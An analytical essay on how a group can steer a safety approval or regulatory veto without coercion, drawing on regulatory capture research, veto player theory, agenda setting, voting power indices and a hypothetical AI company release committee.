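# How a Single Group Can Control a Safety Approval or Regulatory Veto Without Coercion

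## What it means for one group to control a safety veto

Many dangerous activities can go ahead only if a particular person or body approves them. The U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016) chapter forbids anyone to manufacture a new chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reviewed it and made a finding about its risk. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine. Some AI companies have set similar rules for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to approve a release and told the board before going ahead.

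Such rules protect the public only while the people with the power to refuse approval use it for its intended purpose. A group that wants a different result often doesn't need to threaten them. It can help choose who decides, write the procedure, supply the facts, or shape the careers of the people who vote.

A *veto point* is a step in a decision at which a person or body can stop it from going ahead. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls that person or body a *veto player* if the status quo cannot change without their agreement. *Political Arenas* (Immergut, 1990) uses veto points to explain why doctors blocked health insurance reforms in some countries and failed in others. Doctors with private patients opposed much the same reforms in France, Switzerland and Sweden. Well over 90% of Swedish doctors belonged to a single association, while estimates for the French medical unions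 ranged from under 40% to over 60%. Yet the Swedish doctors did worst, because Sweden mostly lacked veto points like France's weak parliament, which passed little, or Switzerland's referendums. By Immergut's account, doctors' strikes never won a political victory. A group's power over a decision depends a good deal on where the veto points are and who can reach them.

### A five-member committee

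Suppose an AI company releases no model until a five-member committee approves it. The members are the head of safety testing, the head of security, the company's senior lawyer, the head of product and an outside scientist. A release needs three yes votes. The chief executive appoints all five members for two-year terms, the head of product sets the agenda, and the members learn about each model mainly from a report by the testing team. The example assumes no bad intent behind this arrangement.

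The committee's vote is a veto point. The approval recorded in its minutes is a *safety sign-off*, which an organisation's own rules require before a risky step. A *faction* is a group that shares a goal, acts together, and is smaller than the body or public the veto exists to serve. Managers whose bonuses depend on launch dates could form one, as could two committee members who think nobody should release powerful models at all. A group can be a faction whether or not it is right.

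### Capture, and what falls short of it

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, that turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. They also require that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", a condition people often forget. A single favourable decision is therefore not capture, and neither is a long run of them if the industry did nothing to bring them about. Although their definition names industry, Carpenter and Moss accept that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulator.

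Because a company committee is not a regulator, this section uses a slightly wider definition of *capture*. A faction has captured a veto when it has lastingly redirected the veto from its original purpose towards the faction's own aims. For example, the product managers have captured the release committee if their efforts make it keep approving launches regardless of the safety test results.

Replacing "the public interest" with "purpose" makes the question easier, but it is still hard. Engstrom (2013) points out that the usual definition requires a conception of the public interest and then a difficult counterfactual inquiry. Even experts disagree about what the public interest is. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts and collected 14 different goals that regulation ought to serve. Preventing harm came up in 15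 of the interviews, far more than any other goal. A committee required by its charter to release models "when the benefits outweigh the risks" has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the regulation, or to replace it and the agency together. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this as simple arithmetic. Let *B* be the benefit of a regulation, *K* its ordinary cost, *C* the damage from capture, and *η* the lowest net benefit that would justify having it. Capture is strong when

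*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

Suppose the release committee prevents 100 units of harm and causes 30 through delay, for a net benefit of 70. If the cutoff is zero, capture that does 40 units of damage is weak, because the net benefit stays positive, and capture that does 80 is strong. The classification depends on the damage rather than on how much control the faction has. Even a committee entirely controlled by the product managers would count as weakly captured if it still stopped enough bad releases to outweigh the harm from delay.

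Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. But their cases come mostly from American government agencies, some of which make many decisions. EPA, for example, was receiving about 1,000 new-chemical submissions a year in 2016. A committee that approves model releases might make only five decisions a year. If one of those five models could do catastrophic damage, a single wrong approval could do more harm than the committee had ever prevented, so asking whether it had happened "repeatedly" would be a poor way to tell if anything had gone wrong.

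Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. They regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need the expertise. Suppose the company's lawyer persuades two colleagues that an alarming test result came from a faulty test, and the committee approves the model over the objection of the head of safety testing. The head of safety testing has lost an argument, and if the lawyer turns out to be mistaken, the committee has made an error, but neither is capture.

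Benefiting from a decision is also weak evidence of having controlled it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which regulated American broadcasting, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Existing stations benefited, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer look at the record turned up no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

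Scholars disagree about how broadly to use the word "capture". Reiss (2014) argues that applying it to a close relationship between industry and regulator condemns the relationship in advance and hides its possible benefits. That is a fair complaint about loose usage, and a reason to require evidence of the redirection itself. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the word much more broadly, listing 27 mechanisms that range from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and "playing victim". Two people independently labelled each of 100 news articles with these mechanisms. Before they discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Careful readers can easily disagree about whether a news story describes capture.

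### A gate that always opens and a gate that never does

A faction may want to control a veto to remove an obstacle, in which case reviewers approve every request. It may also want to use the veto to block every request, or only those from people it disfavors.

Carpenter and Moss have a name for each when industry is in control. *Corrosive capture* makes regulation weaker or cheaper for the firms under it. *Entry-barrier capture* uses regulation to keep competitors out, and it was the main worry of the scholars who developed capture theory in the mid-twentieth century. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has become more common, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed likewise feared AI rules that were too weak. But competitors are not the only people who might misuse the power to block. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) raises the possibility that a powerful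 AI regulator might retaliate against companies that had fallen out of political favour. A committee also fails its purpose if it blocks every release, including one that would fix a dangerous flaw in the model already in use.

The faction often does not have to win a vote, because it can rely on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the deciding body does nothing. If the hypothetical committee does nothing, the model stays unreleased.

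American chemical regulation shows how much the default matters, because Congress reversed it. Under the old law, a new chemical could go to market if EPA failed to reject it within 90 days, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2016). Since June 22, 2016, EPA has had to make an affirmative finding first. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the applicant's fee, but the chemical still can't go to market until EPA makes a decision, according to the agency's *Day 90 Report* (2016). EPA also used to drop a chemical from review if the only problem was a lack of information, which is now a ground for restricting the chemical.

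In February 2023 the audit office of the US Congress, GAO, reported that EPA typically made its finding within the 90 days less than 10% of the time. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the backlog at 571 submissions on June 1, 2026. The new law demanded more work on each chemical, and in the early months many applicants themselves asked EPA to stop the clock while they negotiated terms, so the delays don't show that anyone captured EPA. But delay, which let chemicals through before 2016, now holds them back, so an understaffed EPA would now suit a faction that wanted refusals rather than one that wanted approvals.

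One sentence in the release committee's rules could produce the same reversal. Three members who dislike a model can now block its release by not attending. If the company instead let every release proceed unless the committee objected within ten working days, their absence would let the model through.

### Four routes without a threat

The most direct way to get approval is to appoint people who would approve anyway. If three of the five committee members are cautious and the chief executive replaces one of them with someone who favors fast releases, the majority flips even though every member still votes sincerely. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration in which political appointees measurably affected the regulator's actions, beyond the influence of the mining industry. But elected governments ordinarily steer agencies through appointments, so a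 new majority is at most a reason to investigate.

A group can achieve a similar result through the rules while the same five people keep their seats. Somebody decides how many votes an approval takes, how many members must attend, and which cases reach the committee. If the company classes a new model as an "update" instead of a "release", the committee never meets. Carpenter and Moss describe banks doing the same on a larger scale, choosing their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator.

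A safety body's decisions also depend on the information it receives. Honest and independent members will approve a dangerous model if the testing team had time for only the easy tests, or if the summary leaves out the failures. This can happen without bad faith. Moss and Carpenter discuss a theoretical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry depend on that industry for specialised information. Their decisions then tend to favour the industry even though they are trying to serve the public, but this may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Outside experts are only a partial remedy, since a faction can also influence the professions that supply them.

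The remaining way to control a veto is through the careers of the people who hold it. All members of the release committee depend on the chief executive for reappointment, and most also depend on the chief executive for promotion. In government, the usual concern is the "revolving door" between regulators and the firms they regulate. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but stress that this is far from proof.

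The routes overlap. If a body's members share a background and a social circle with the faction, and hear mostly from it, they may come to see things its way. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but require, as they do for any other kind of capture, that the faction set out to produce the shared outlook and that the public be worse off for it.

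### Where threats and bribes begin

*Coercion* means getting agreement by threats or force, as when the chief executive tells the outside scientist to vote yes or see her reputation ruined. The philosopher Kiener's *Coercion* similarly defines it as using force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. An ordinary appointment, vote, argument or reorganisation is not coercion.

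A bribe isn't usually considered coercion either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, philosophers commonly distinguish a threat from an offer by asking whether refusing it would leave a person worse off than if it had never been made. Refusing cash for a vote would not, so the cash is an offer. Bribery is still separate from the four routes because it is a corrupt purchase of one particular decision. Moss and Carpenter think outright purchase is the exception in the United States and that unspoken understandings are far more typical.

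Coercion is hard to distinguish from ordinary incentives when jobs are at stake. Few people would call it coercive to warn an employee that they will be fired if they do no work, because that is a normal condition of employment. "Vote no and I will end your term" is more like a threat if members can normally expect reappointment, and more like an offer of a second term in exchange for a vote if they can't. Suppose instead that the chief executive says nothing, but members notice that nobody who votes no ever gets a second term. Under Robert Nozick's influential analysis, coercion requires the coercer to communicate a claim about what will follow, so this case is not coercive, although the members may vote exactly as they would have under a threat.

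### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help identify capture, but each has limits. Formal theory shows what could happen if its assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually among people with little at stake. Statistical studies find patterns across many real decisions, but they cannot easily distinguish a captured official from one who honestly disagrees. Official inquiries can obtain internal documents, but most follow serious failures, so they reveal little about how often the same arrangements worked. Court and personnel records show who left and when, but less often why. A company's written rules may differ from its practice. Even a frank document can mislead. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the railroads' new federal regulator, predicting that it would eventually adopt the railroads' view.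 Scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only what Olney expected the regulator to do.

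## Theory of vetoes and committee rules

Tsebelis developed his theory of veto players to compare national governments, but the reasoning applies to any decision that needs more than one person's agreement. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) distinguishes individual veto players from collective ones. A president who can refuse to sign a bill is an individual veto player. A parliament is a collective one, because its members decide by vote. The five-member release committee is also a collective veto player. None of its members has a veto, since any three can approve a release without the other two.

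Voting habits can change the number of veto players while the rules stay the same. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) imagines a parliament of five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If any three parties may combine, the parliament as a whole is one veto player. If parties 1, 2 and 3 always govern together, each becomes a veto player because their majority fails when any of them leaves, and fewer changes can pass. Similarly, if three members of a five-member release committee approve releases only as a group, each of the three has a veto in practice and the other two have no influence.

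### Which outcomes can beat the status quo

In the theory, each player has an ideal point, the outcome that player likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to it. The *winset* of the status quo is the set of outcomes that enough players prefer to it, so if the winset is empty, the status quo cannot change.

Release policies can be placed on a line from 0, no release (the status quo), to 10, unrestricted release. The developer wants 10 but needs the agreement of a reviewer whose ideal is 3, perhaps access for a few hundred vetted customers. Both 0 and 6 are three points from her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 6, under the usual convention that she says yes when indifferent. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) gives the general formula for one dimension. A player with ideal point *x* facing a status quo *s* accepts everything between *s* and 2*x* − *s*,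 which here is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6.

Adding a reviewer at 1, who accepts nothing above 2, shrinks the winset from the stretch between 0 and 6 to the stretch between 0 and 2. A reviewer at 0 would empty it. Tsebelis shows that an extra veto player can never enlarge the winset, because anything the larger group accepts was already acceptable to the original players. Moving two veto players further apart along a line can't enlarge it either. So the more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the harder the status quo is to change. Tsebelis calls this *policy stability* and takes no position on whether it is good, which depends on whether one likes the status quo.

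Collective players are harder to analyse than individuals because different majorities can form within them. Suppose the committee also decides how much to spend on securing the model, so that each member's ideal is a point on a plane. Tsebelis uses a result from voting theory to bound what a majority will accept. Any group has a central circle called the *yolk*, usually small, with centre *C* and radius *r*. If the status quo lies at distance *d* from *C*, every outcome that a majority prefers to it lies within *d* + 2*r* of *C*. A single person has a yolk of radius zero. When members' views give the committee a larger yolk, the bound is looser, so a proposer may find more ways to assemble a majority than in a united committee.

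Tsebelis's real-world example of such a change is the Single European Act, which the members of the European Community signed in the 1980s. Until then, their Council of Ministers customarily decided by unanimity, so every government was a veto player. The Act let the Council decide many matters by qualified majority, which made it one collective veto player. Within five years, the Council had passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market. The timing fits the theory, though governments that sign such a treaty presumably also want more laws.

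### The advantage of making the offer

Which proposal in the winset passes depends on who makes the offer. If the developer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the reviewer at 3, it offers 6, and she accepts a release twice as permissive as the one she wanted. If she could make the offer, she would propose 3, and the developer would accept because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is. The right to propose therefore shifts the outcome by three points without changing anyone's opinion.

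If a reviewer whose ideal is 5 replaces her, he will accept anything up to 10, so the developer gets an unrestricted release. A two-point change in the reviewer's ideal has moved the result by four points. The new reviewer would still prefer a much narrower release than the developer would. He votes honestly and has a veto, and the written sign-off rules have not changed.

Replacing a committee member affects the outcome only if it changes the position of the middle member. Suppose the head of safety testing is at 1, the outside scientist at 3, the head of security at 4, the lawyer at 6 and the head of product at 10. The developer needs three votes. The head of product and the lawyer will accept anything on the line, and the head of security, who is the middle member, will accept up to 8, so the developer proposes 8. Replacing the lawyer with an enthusiast at 10 changes nothing, because the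 developer already had that vote. Replacing the head of safety testing with someone at 5 moves the middle position from 4 to 5 and gives the developer three members who accept 10.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, adds that the proposer's advantage shrinks as the winset does. With a reviewer at 1, the outcome would be 2 if the developer proposed and 1 if the reviewer did, so the right to propose is worth only one point. If no change can pass, it makes no difference who proposes.

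The agenda setter is whoever decides on the final version that goes to a vote, who may not be the person who appears to be leading the discussion. Tsebelis points out that Congress fixes the final text of a bill and the president can then only sign or veto it, although American textbooks describe the president as setting the agenda. The Clinton administration drafted a health care plan, but congressional committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed. In a company, the testing team may write the first draft of a release plan, but if another group decides on the version that goes to the vote, that group is the agenda setter.

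This reasoning goes back to Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which models local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. Because nobody can put a rival proposal on the ballot, the official can raise spending above the level the median voter wants, up to the largest figure that half the voters still prefer to the fallback. Earlier economists had often assumed that competition between candidates would push spending to the median voter's preferred level.

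The worse the fallback, the further a proposer can push the outcome beyond what voters want. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one. The decisive voter also changes with the old bridge's condition, and is not always the median voter.

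The same thing happens on the release line. Suppose the company's rules already allow every new model a small trial, at 2, without anyone's approval. The reviewer at 3 is now nearly satisfied with the default, so she accepts nothing above 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The developer gets 4 instead of 6. The reviewer has lost control over small trials, but the result is closer to what she wanted. Romer and Rosenthal found this paradox in taxation, where most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them.

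The default can also be worse than 0. If the model already in use has a dangerous flaw that the new one fixes, the reviewer may think doing nothing is as bad as a release at 9, and she will then accept up to 9. A strict default is therefore not always a strong check. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to bills before Congress in the 1970s that would require federal programmes to get fresh budget authority at least every five years, with a review starting from zero. They warned that agencies running programmes that nobody would allow to lapse might end up with larger budgets.

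Romer and Rosenthal describe the agenda setter as exercising a "threat" over the voters, but this isn't coercion as defined above, because in their analysis the law fixes the fallback and the official merely declines to offer anything better. A developer may have more control over the fallback. If it could easily fix the flawed model separately, but withholds the fix so that the reviewer has to accept a wide release, it comes much closer to making a threat.

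The model relies on strong assumptions: a single vote, full turnout, and an agenda setter who knows exactly what each voter will accept. Under those conditions the reviewer gains nothing by refusing 6 in the hope of being offered 4, because no second offer will come. A safety committee that expects to see the same developer next month can refuse now and might get better offers later by building a reputation for refusing. Laboratory experiments on agenda control test how people behave when they can say no.

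Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using real votes. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without a referendum depended on a figure from 1916, increased by 6% a year. Districts with a low figure therefore faced a worse fallback. If the model is right, they should have spent more than otherwise similar districts with a high figure. Under the older theory, the 1916 figure should have made no difference.

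### A second reviewer who changes nothing

Suppose the company responds to criticism by adding a second reviewer, whose ideal is 4, and requiring both reviewers to agree. The new reviewer accepts anything up to 8, but the first, whose ideal is 3, still refuses anything above 6. The developer therefore proposes 6, as before, and the second veto has no effect on the release.

Tsebelis calls such a player *absorbed*. An absorbed veto changes nothing, because its holder never objects to anything the other veto players would accept. The first reviewer and the developer absorb any reviewer between 3 and 10, even if there are 20 of them. A reviewer at 2 would not be absorbed and would bring the result down to 4.

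Tsebelis proves that this holds for any number of issues. A boundary halfway between an outcome and the status quo separates the ideal points of players who prefer the outcome from those of players who prefer the status quo. If all the existing veto players prefer the outcome, their ideal points are all on its side of the boundary. A newcomer's ideal point must be on that side too if it lies among theirs, meaning that any move would take it further from at least one of them. The newcomer then also prefers the outcome and has no reason to veto it.

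Whether a veto is absorbed depends on the current preferences of everyone involved. The French president can refuse to sign government ordinances. Tsebelis treats this veto as absorbed when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. When the right won a parliamentary majority under François Mitterrand, a Socialist, it tried to legislate by ordinance, and he refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his agreement.

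The second reviewer could also become useful later. If the company replaced the first reviewer with someone at 5, the second, at 4, would hold the release to 8 instead of 10. The second reviewer may also care about something the first ignores, such as whether thieves could copy the model. If security is added as a second axis, the second reviewer might no longer lie between the first reviewer and the developer. An absorbed veto can therefore be worth keeping as insurance, but it isn't evidence that today's releases get stricter scrutiny.

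### Rules that hand over a decision

A *quorum* is the number of members who must be present for a body's decision to be valid. Suppose the release committee decides by a majority of those present and has a quorum of four. Three members favour a release and two oppose it. If all five attend, the opponents lose by 3 to 2. If the two opponents stay away, only three members are present and the committee can't decide anything. The default outcome then stands, so the two opponents have an effective veto that isn't in the rules.

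If a body has *n* members and a quorum of *q*, *n* − *q* + 1 absences are enough to prevent a quorum. Lowering the quorum makes a boycott harder but allows a smaller group to approve a proposal.

| Quorum (of five members) | Absences that prevent a decision | Votes that can approve at the smallest valid meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority, a quorum of three lets two members approve a release by holding the vote when two colleagues are travelling. Any member can block every decision by staying away if the quorum is five. Vacancies can also deprive a committee of its quorum, as they have at several American federal agencies, so whoever appoints the members can stop it from acting by leaving seats empty.

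Some rules instead require a fixed number of yes votes, however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Tsebelis calculates this effect for the European Parliament, which could propose certain amendments only with the support of more than half of all its members. If a share *a* of the members is absent, the required share of those present is (1/2)/(1 − *a*). With a quarter of the members absent, an amendment needs two thirds of those present, and with half absent it needs every vote. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays and making the reduction of absenteeism a top priority. If the release committee always needs three yes votes and two of its five members are absent, the other three must all vote yes.

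Members who always vote the same way have a similar effect. Tsebelis gives the example of a parliament with six equal parties, one of which opposes every proposal. The normal majority of four out of six becomes four out of the other five. French governments in the 1940s and 1950s made their own majorities harder to reach in this way, often announcing that they would not count Communist votes in their favour. On the release committee, a member who approves everything leaves the developer needing only two votes from the other four.

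*Recusal*, when a member steps aside because of a conflict of interest, can turn a majority into a tie. Suppose the committee opposes a release by 3 to 2, but one of the three opponents has to step aside because her husband works for a competitor, leaving the vote at 2 to 2. If a tie counts as a refusal, nothing changes. If the chair has a casting vote and favours the release, it goes ahead. Even if everyone agrees that the recusal was proper, a faction that chooses which conflicts to raise, or which member rules on them, can reverse decisions by enforcing an ethics rule selectively.

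Counting silence as consent changes the default outcome. Tsebelis usually writes about beating the status quo, but he notes in both the 1995 article and the 2002 book that "default" would be the more accurate term. In the committee with members at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10, three members would rather have no release than an unrestricted release at 10. If approval needs three yes votes, the proposal fails even if one of those opponents is ill. If the release proceeds unless three members object, one opponent's illness lets it through, although the members, their opinions and the threshold of three are the same.

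Delegation often works in the same way. A five-member committee may let the head of product approve "minor" releases but keep the power to reverse those approvals by majority vote. The committee formally gives up no power, but opponents of a release now have to find out about it, get it onto an agenda and assemble three votes. Previously, the developer had to get the release onto the agenda and win the votes. Delegating to a subcommittee of three creates a different problem, because two people can then decide for all five.

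The chair's control of the calendar may matter more than any of these. A chair who opposes a release can leave it off the agenda, which amounts to a veto if the default is no release. A chair who supports it can call the vote when the opponents are away. If there are more than two options, the chair can sometimes determine which one wins by choosing the order of the votes.

Suppose three members are choosing between a full release, a limited release and no release. Ana prefers them in that order. Ben prefers limited, then none, then full. Chloe prefers none, then full, then limited. Full beats limited by two votes to one, limited beats none, and none beats full. These majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility known since Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If everyone votes sincerely, a chair who wants a full release can get it by having the committee choose first between limited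 and none. Limited wins that vote, then loses to full. The chair could make either of the other options win by saving it for the last vote.

Members who think ahead can defeat this plan. Ben can see that a first-round win for limited leads to a full release, which he likes least, so he votes for none in the first round. None then wins both rounds. But a chair who expects this can change the order again. If the first vote is between none and full, and the winner then faces limited, a win for none leads to a limited release and a win for full leads to a full one. Ana and Chloe both prefer full to limited, so they vote for full, and the chair gets the full release. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, criticises earlier work that found the agenda setter to be much weaker when everyone votes strategically. That work considered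 only one special type of agenda. With every type that common parliamentary practice permits allowed, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

All of these rules can change, so it matters who can change them. *Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis, 2025) argues that constitutional amendments emerge when the existing rules keep many different actors from achieving their goals. Amending a constitution usually takes broad agreement. But if a chief executive alone can amend a release committee's charter, the chief executive can remove any veto in it.

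### Measuring the power of a vote

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to calculate how much power a voting rule gives each member. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, in some order. The *pivotal member* is the one whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's *Shapley-Shubik index* is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

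Take three shareholders, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and suppose a decision needs 51. There are six possible orders.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 2/3, while B and C each have an index of 1/6. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because A needs the support of just one of them, and it can be either.

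A member can also have a vote but no power. In 1958 the Council of the European Economic Community had six members. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the European Commission needed a qualified majority of 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the countries before it had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number. Its index was therefore zero, compared with about 23% for each large country and 15% each for Belgium and the Netherlands. Other qualified-majority decisions needed 12 votes from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could matter there as the fourth country beside the three large ones. Where the treaty required unanimity, Luxembourg had a veto.

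The index also measures what a faction gains by voting together. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, each member has an index of 1/5. If two members always vote as a bloc, there are effectively four voters, and the bloc is pivotal whenever it comes second or third. Its index is therefore 1/2, compared with a combined 2/5 for the two members voting separately. A chair with a casting vote on a committee of four also has an index of 1/2, so the recusal described earlier would more than double the chair's power.

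If three members of a five-member committee agree to vote as a bloc, they control the committee. If they settle the bloc's position by majority vote among themselves, two of the five members can decide every vote.

These figures reflect only the committee's rules, because the calculation treats every order as equally likely, as if members had no lasting opinions. In the earlier example with two reviewers at 3 and 4 and a developer at 10, all three must agree, so each has an index of 1/3, even though the reviewer at 4 never changes the result. The index may be useful for designing a committee before its members are known, but determining whether a faction controls an existing committee requires knowing what the members want.

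### Where the preferences come from

The main difficulty with Tsebelis's theory is showing what people with a veto wanted in a particular case. Ganghof accepts the theory's basic idea, that they use the veto to further their interests, but regards it as common sense. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they often infer them from behaviour, including the behaviour they are trying to explain. If a reviewer approved a release at 10, a researcher can easily conclude that her ideal must have been at least 5, and then offer that ideal as the reason for the approval. Ganghof warns that such explanations are always at risk of being circular.

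One of Ganghof's examples is taxation. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, including some with left-wing governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis had explained the size of the cuts partly by how many veto players each country had and how far apart their positions were. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies, though their goals could have stayed the same. Similarly, a safety reviewer who becomes more permissive after seeing reassuring test results has changed her beliefs without being captured.

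The distinction between goals and beliefs also makes appointments a less reliable means of control. Tsebelis expects judges will usually be absorbed, because politicians choose judges who agree with them. But Ganghof describes how German parties and constitutional judges shared the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally and still came to disagree about actual tax laws, because the parties had to consider budgets and elections while the judges needed a position they could defend in law. If a chief executive appoints a like-minded scientist to the release committee, the job may change what the scientist is willing to sign.

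Ganghof also questions the assumption that players care only about policy. He suggests measuring a player's *sacrifice ratio*, which he developed with Thomas Bräuninger. This ratio is the greatest distance from her ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance from her ideal to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory it is always 1. An opposition party that would lose votes by helping the government might have a ratio of 0.6. A small coalition party that benefits from being seen to get things done might have a ratio above 1, meaning it would accept policies it likes less than the status quo.

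A reviewer at 3 with a ratio of 0.6 refuses anything above 4.8. If saying yes helps her career and her ratio is 1.5, she accepts anything up to 7.5, which by her own standards is worse than no release. A reviewer who thinks releasing too much is far more dangerous than releasing too little would also have a ratio below 1, for reasons unrelated to her career.

This makes it hard to infer the cause of a decision from its outcome. A release at 7.5 could mean that the company had replaced the reviewer at 3 with one at 3.75, that the original reviewer was thinking about her promotion, or that good evidence had persuaded her to move to 3.75. The theory fits all three explanations equally well, but only some of them could be capture.

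In practice, veto holders sometimes refuse offers they prefer to the status quo. In *Review symposium*, by Tsebelis, Thies and colleagues (2026), Michael Thies writes that Japanese opposition parties used their control of the upper house between 2007 and 2012 to block legislation, mainly to bring governments down. By his account, six governments collapsed in less than six years. In the same symposium, Tsebelis applies his standard model to a book by Ganghof, who replies that the model assumes players care only about policy. If they have other motives, Ganghof writes, the agenda setter's power may be much smaller.

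König, Luig and colleagues (2010) come closest to answering the question of measurement in *Measuring Policy Positions of Veto Players in Parliamentary Democracies*, a chapter in a book that Tsebelis co-edited. They accept that researchers had been using fixed estimates of party positions that ignored context, and they offer a computer method that picks out the sentences in election manifestos relevant to a particular ministry and estimates the party's position from those. For German parties, the resulting positions varied over time and between ministries, as one would expect of real positions. The answer is only partial because a manifesto contains what a party chose to publish, and the members of a company's safety committee don't publish manifestos.

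Ganghof also doubts that the usual tests could ever have refuted the theory. Tsebelis had found that governments whose parties were far apart passed fewer important labour laws, with the most divided passing about one fewer than single-party governments. According to Ganghof, this result depends on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and is not statistically significant without them. He also thinks that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the crude measure of party positions and kept the theory. *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, a later work by Ganghof and Schulze, separates the pure theory, which consists of deductions like the ones above, from the further assumptions needed to apply it to the world, which can be wrong even when the deductions are valid.

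For the same reason, the theory can't show how often anyone takes over a veto in these ways. Under the quorum rule, two members out of five could block every release by staying at home, but we can't infer from the rule how many committees have two members who would do it.

Veto player theory's central prediction, that governments pass fewer reforms when their parties are further apart, has had mixed results. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) tested it on about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries and found no support when it treated all types of government alike. The prediction did hold for coalitions that had a majority and needed every party's votes to keep it, where every party counted as a veto player really was one.

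## Theory of information and incentives: reviewers who can say no but rarely do

Veto player theory assumes that people know what they are voting on. When the reviewer at 3 accepted a release at 6, she knew what that release would involve. A real reviewer who depends on the developer for her facts can lose control of the decision even if she keeps her veto and her opinions.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them.

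### A reviewer without time to look

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a proposer and a reviewer consider several projects that look identical at first. The reviewer's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the proposer's favourite is worth *b* to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets *αB* on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets *βb* on average. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests match. Some projects are so bad that a person who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

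Both then investigate. The reviewer learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, while the proposer learns everything with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort. If the reviewer learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If only the proposer does, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither does, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the reviewer can expect

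*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the reviewer learns the facts 20% of the time and the proposer learns them 90% of the time. She makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% she approves his plan because she has nothing else to go on, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens. If there is an even chance that they prefer the same plan, then in 36% of all cases she approves a plan she would have replaced had she known more, even though she is always free to refuse.

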